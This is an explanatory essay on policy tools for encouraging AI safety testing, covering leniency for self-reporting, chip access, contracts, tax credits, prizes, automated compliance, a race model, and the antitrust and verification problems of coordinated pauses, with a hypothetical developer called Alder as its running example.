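Suppose an AI regulator copied this policy and Alder found that it had tested a model with an outdated set of exercises, a breach that carries a $10 million fine. As long as Alder reran the test, the fine would fall to $2.5 million if an engineer had found the mistake by chance, or to zero if a planned internal review had found it. Either way, Alder would have to give up the money it had saved through the breach. The $2.5 million difference gives Alder a reason to run planned reviews.

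Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) studied companies that reported their own violations to environmental regulators. The companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. This shift seems to have been justified on average, though the companies that reported may have been planning to improve anyway. A company could abuse this trust by reporting many trivial faults to avoid inspections, so a regulator should keep inspecting some of the companies that report.

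Outside researchers may need protection too, because a company could sue someone who breaks its terms of use to expose a flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only for those who follow established good practice. It also advises lawmakers not to leave a gap in which nobody is liable for harm.

### Chips, contracts and money

A government can also attach safety conditions to things that developers want, or pay for safety work more directly.

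| Design | What earns the reward | Who measures it | Who pays | How Alder could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced chips | Accepting oversight of large training runs | A regulator or international agency | Developers, and chipmakers that lose sales | Train on chips it already owns |
| Government contracts | Passing an audit or scoring well on safety | The agency buying the system | Taxpayers | Test the government's version carefully and neglect the others |
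| Tax credits | Spending on safety | The tax authority | Taxpayers | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Prizes | Solving a stated problem | Judges, or a test fixed in advance | A government or donor | Find a solution that works only on the test |
| Required budget share | Nothing, but the company avoids a penalty | The regulator's accountants | The developer | Choose safety projects that mainly improve its product |

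Access to chips may be the strongest incentive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments let a company accumulate the latest AI chips only if it accepts regulation. Similarly, a country could be allowed to import the chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. For many of the steps in making these chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, so governments would have few suppliers to control. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less effective if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

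Access to chips is normally another pass-or-fail reward. A regulator could instead allow a company larger training runs as its safety record improved, but the regulator would need a trustworthy measure of that record.

Government contracts can reward extra safety work more easily, because a purchasing agency can give points for safety when it compares bids. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends including audits in public purchasing, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. But the reward may be too small to change a company's conduct. A $500 million contract would be less than 1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion a year.

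**Tax credits** make good testing cheaper without requiring anyone to judge its quality. In the running example, a proper test costs Alder $40 million more than a shallow one. A 25% credit would cut the difference to $30 million. But companies can relabel other spending as testing to claim the credit. When China gave tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 24% of reported research spending was relabelled.

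Prizes pay for results, so they suit problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a way past a model's safeguards. A donor can also promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist. Governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. But a tester who searches carefully and finds no danger wins nothing, and a small research group may need the money before it starts.

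**Required budget shares** guarantee funding for safety work. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on major companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company under such a requirement has one less reason to skimp on testing, because it can't keep the money it saves. It can still choose what to study, though, and will tend to favour research that makes its products more useful. The requirement also gives it no reason to spend more than the required share.

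### Making checkable work cheaper

AI may soon do much of the routine work that safety rules require. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to run safety tests, monitor for incidents, file reports and track changes in the law. Some expense and delay would remain, because software can't guard a data centre's doors, replace human testers where a rule requires them, or shorten a six-month waiting period.

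Automating the paperwork could improve the rest of a safety team's work. In the earlier model, with k = 0.5 and strong pressure to produce documents (s = 6), quality fell to 1.33. If software produced the documents without using any of the team's time, the team would raise quality to 4. This assumes that the company lets its staff use the saved time for a better search instead of dismissing them.

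O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some rules take effect only once automation has made them cheap to follow. Their example is a law against exporting models that would help untrained people engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the government confirmed that a tool could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, while passing no more than 1% of dangerous models and failing no more than 1% of harmless ones. This would protect small companies from high costs, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models might arrive before the tool does.

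Another proposal is to reward companies that use approved tools properly. These companies might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume they had complied. Companies that gave the tool false or misleading information would lose these benefits.

Even an accurate tool could be unsafe to rely on if a company can use it repeatedly. Suppose Alder submits 100 slightly different versions of a dangerous model, and the tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. There is a 63% chance that at least one version passes, and the attempts would cost Alder only $1 million. The regulator would have to limit the number of attempts or examine the failed ones.

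It is less clear how far automation will reduce the work that requires judgement. An AI tester can try far more attacks than a person, and it may find some that people would miss. But someone still has to decide whether it tested for the right problems and whether its findings should delay a release. A tool built on the developer's own model could also share that model's blind spots.

### Why competition makes safety expensive

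Competition accounts for much of what a developer gives up by testing carefully. If Birch spends six weeks on a test, Alder can use those weeks to win Birch's customers. A policy that reduces this loss gives developers less reason to cut testing short, without anyone having to measure their effort.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

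A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose Birch has a capability of 0.7 and Alder 0.5, and both know this. Birch would like to be perfectly safe, but if it takes too many precautions, Alder can overtake it by taking fewer. Birch's lead is 0.2, so the highest safety level it can choose without risking being overtaken is 0.2/e.

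| Enmity (e) | Birch's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

In the row where e is 0.5, if Birch chooses a safety level of 0.4, Alder can win only by going below 0.2, which would give it less than 0.2 on average. Letting Birch win gives Alder half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it doesn't try to win. If Birch chose 0.5 instead, Alder could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

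A smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. If the two companies were equally capable and knew it, neither could take any precautions without being overtaken. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger. More surprisingly, giving teams more information about each other's capabilities can also increase it. Publishing capability results may therefore make the race more dangerous, though the model doesn't include regulators or customers who could use the information to demand more safety.

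The model exaggerates today's competition by assuming a single race with a single winner, whereas several developers now make money at once and release new systems every few months. But it does suggest two remedies: making losing less painful and stopping rivals from gaining by taking fewer precautions. OpenAI tried the first in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Nobody outside the company could enforce that promise.

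A common testing period would reduce what a developer gains from a shallow test. Suppose Alder gains $40 million from a shallow test, $30 million of it from reaching customers before its rivals. If every developer had to wait the same six weeks, Alder would gain only $10 million. With a 2% chance of proving that the test was shallow, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $2 billion to $500 million.

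### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept, as well as industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic didn't commit to either of the latter two on its own. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed about pacing the frontier and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat.

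Neither these statements nor the White House accord sets a limit on training or a common release date, and President Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Axios reported that the United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to further talks, but these don't limit what either country's developers may build. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, it did so alone, with no assurance that its rivals would wait.

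#### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to delay their products may break the Sherman Act, and good intentions are a weak defence. A society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. It held that the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of AI developers that meet to discuss slowing down. The developers could agree to do no more safety work than the required minimum, or use a pause to keep prices high and new rivals out. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers could have cleaned emissions better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so.

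A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of this antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Without such a law, developers could ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but officials would have to decide that it covers AI safety. Sharing test methods is less risky than coordinating release dates, since it doesn't have to restrict what anyone sells.

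#### The verification problem

A developer that secretly kept training while its rivals paused could gain a decisive lead, so each developer would want proof that the others had stopped. Large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need huge data centres. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, its owner may be using it for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing else about the work. Small experiments that lead to better algorithms are much harder to detect, and a pause among American companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

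Release dates are the easiest thing to verify. If every developer had to wait six weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, customers would notice an early launch. Inspectors would still have to confirm when training ended and whether the company was already using the model internally. Alder could leave its testers idle for the six weeks, but that would no longer get its model to customers sooner.
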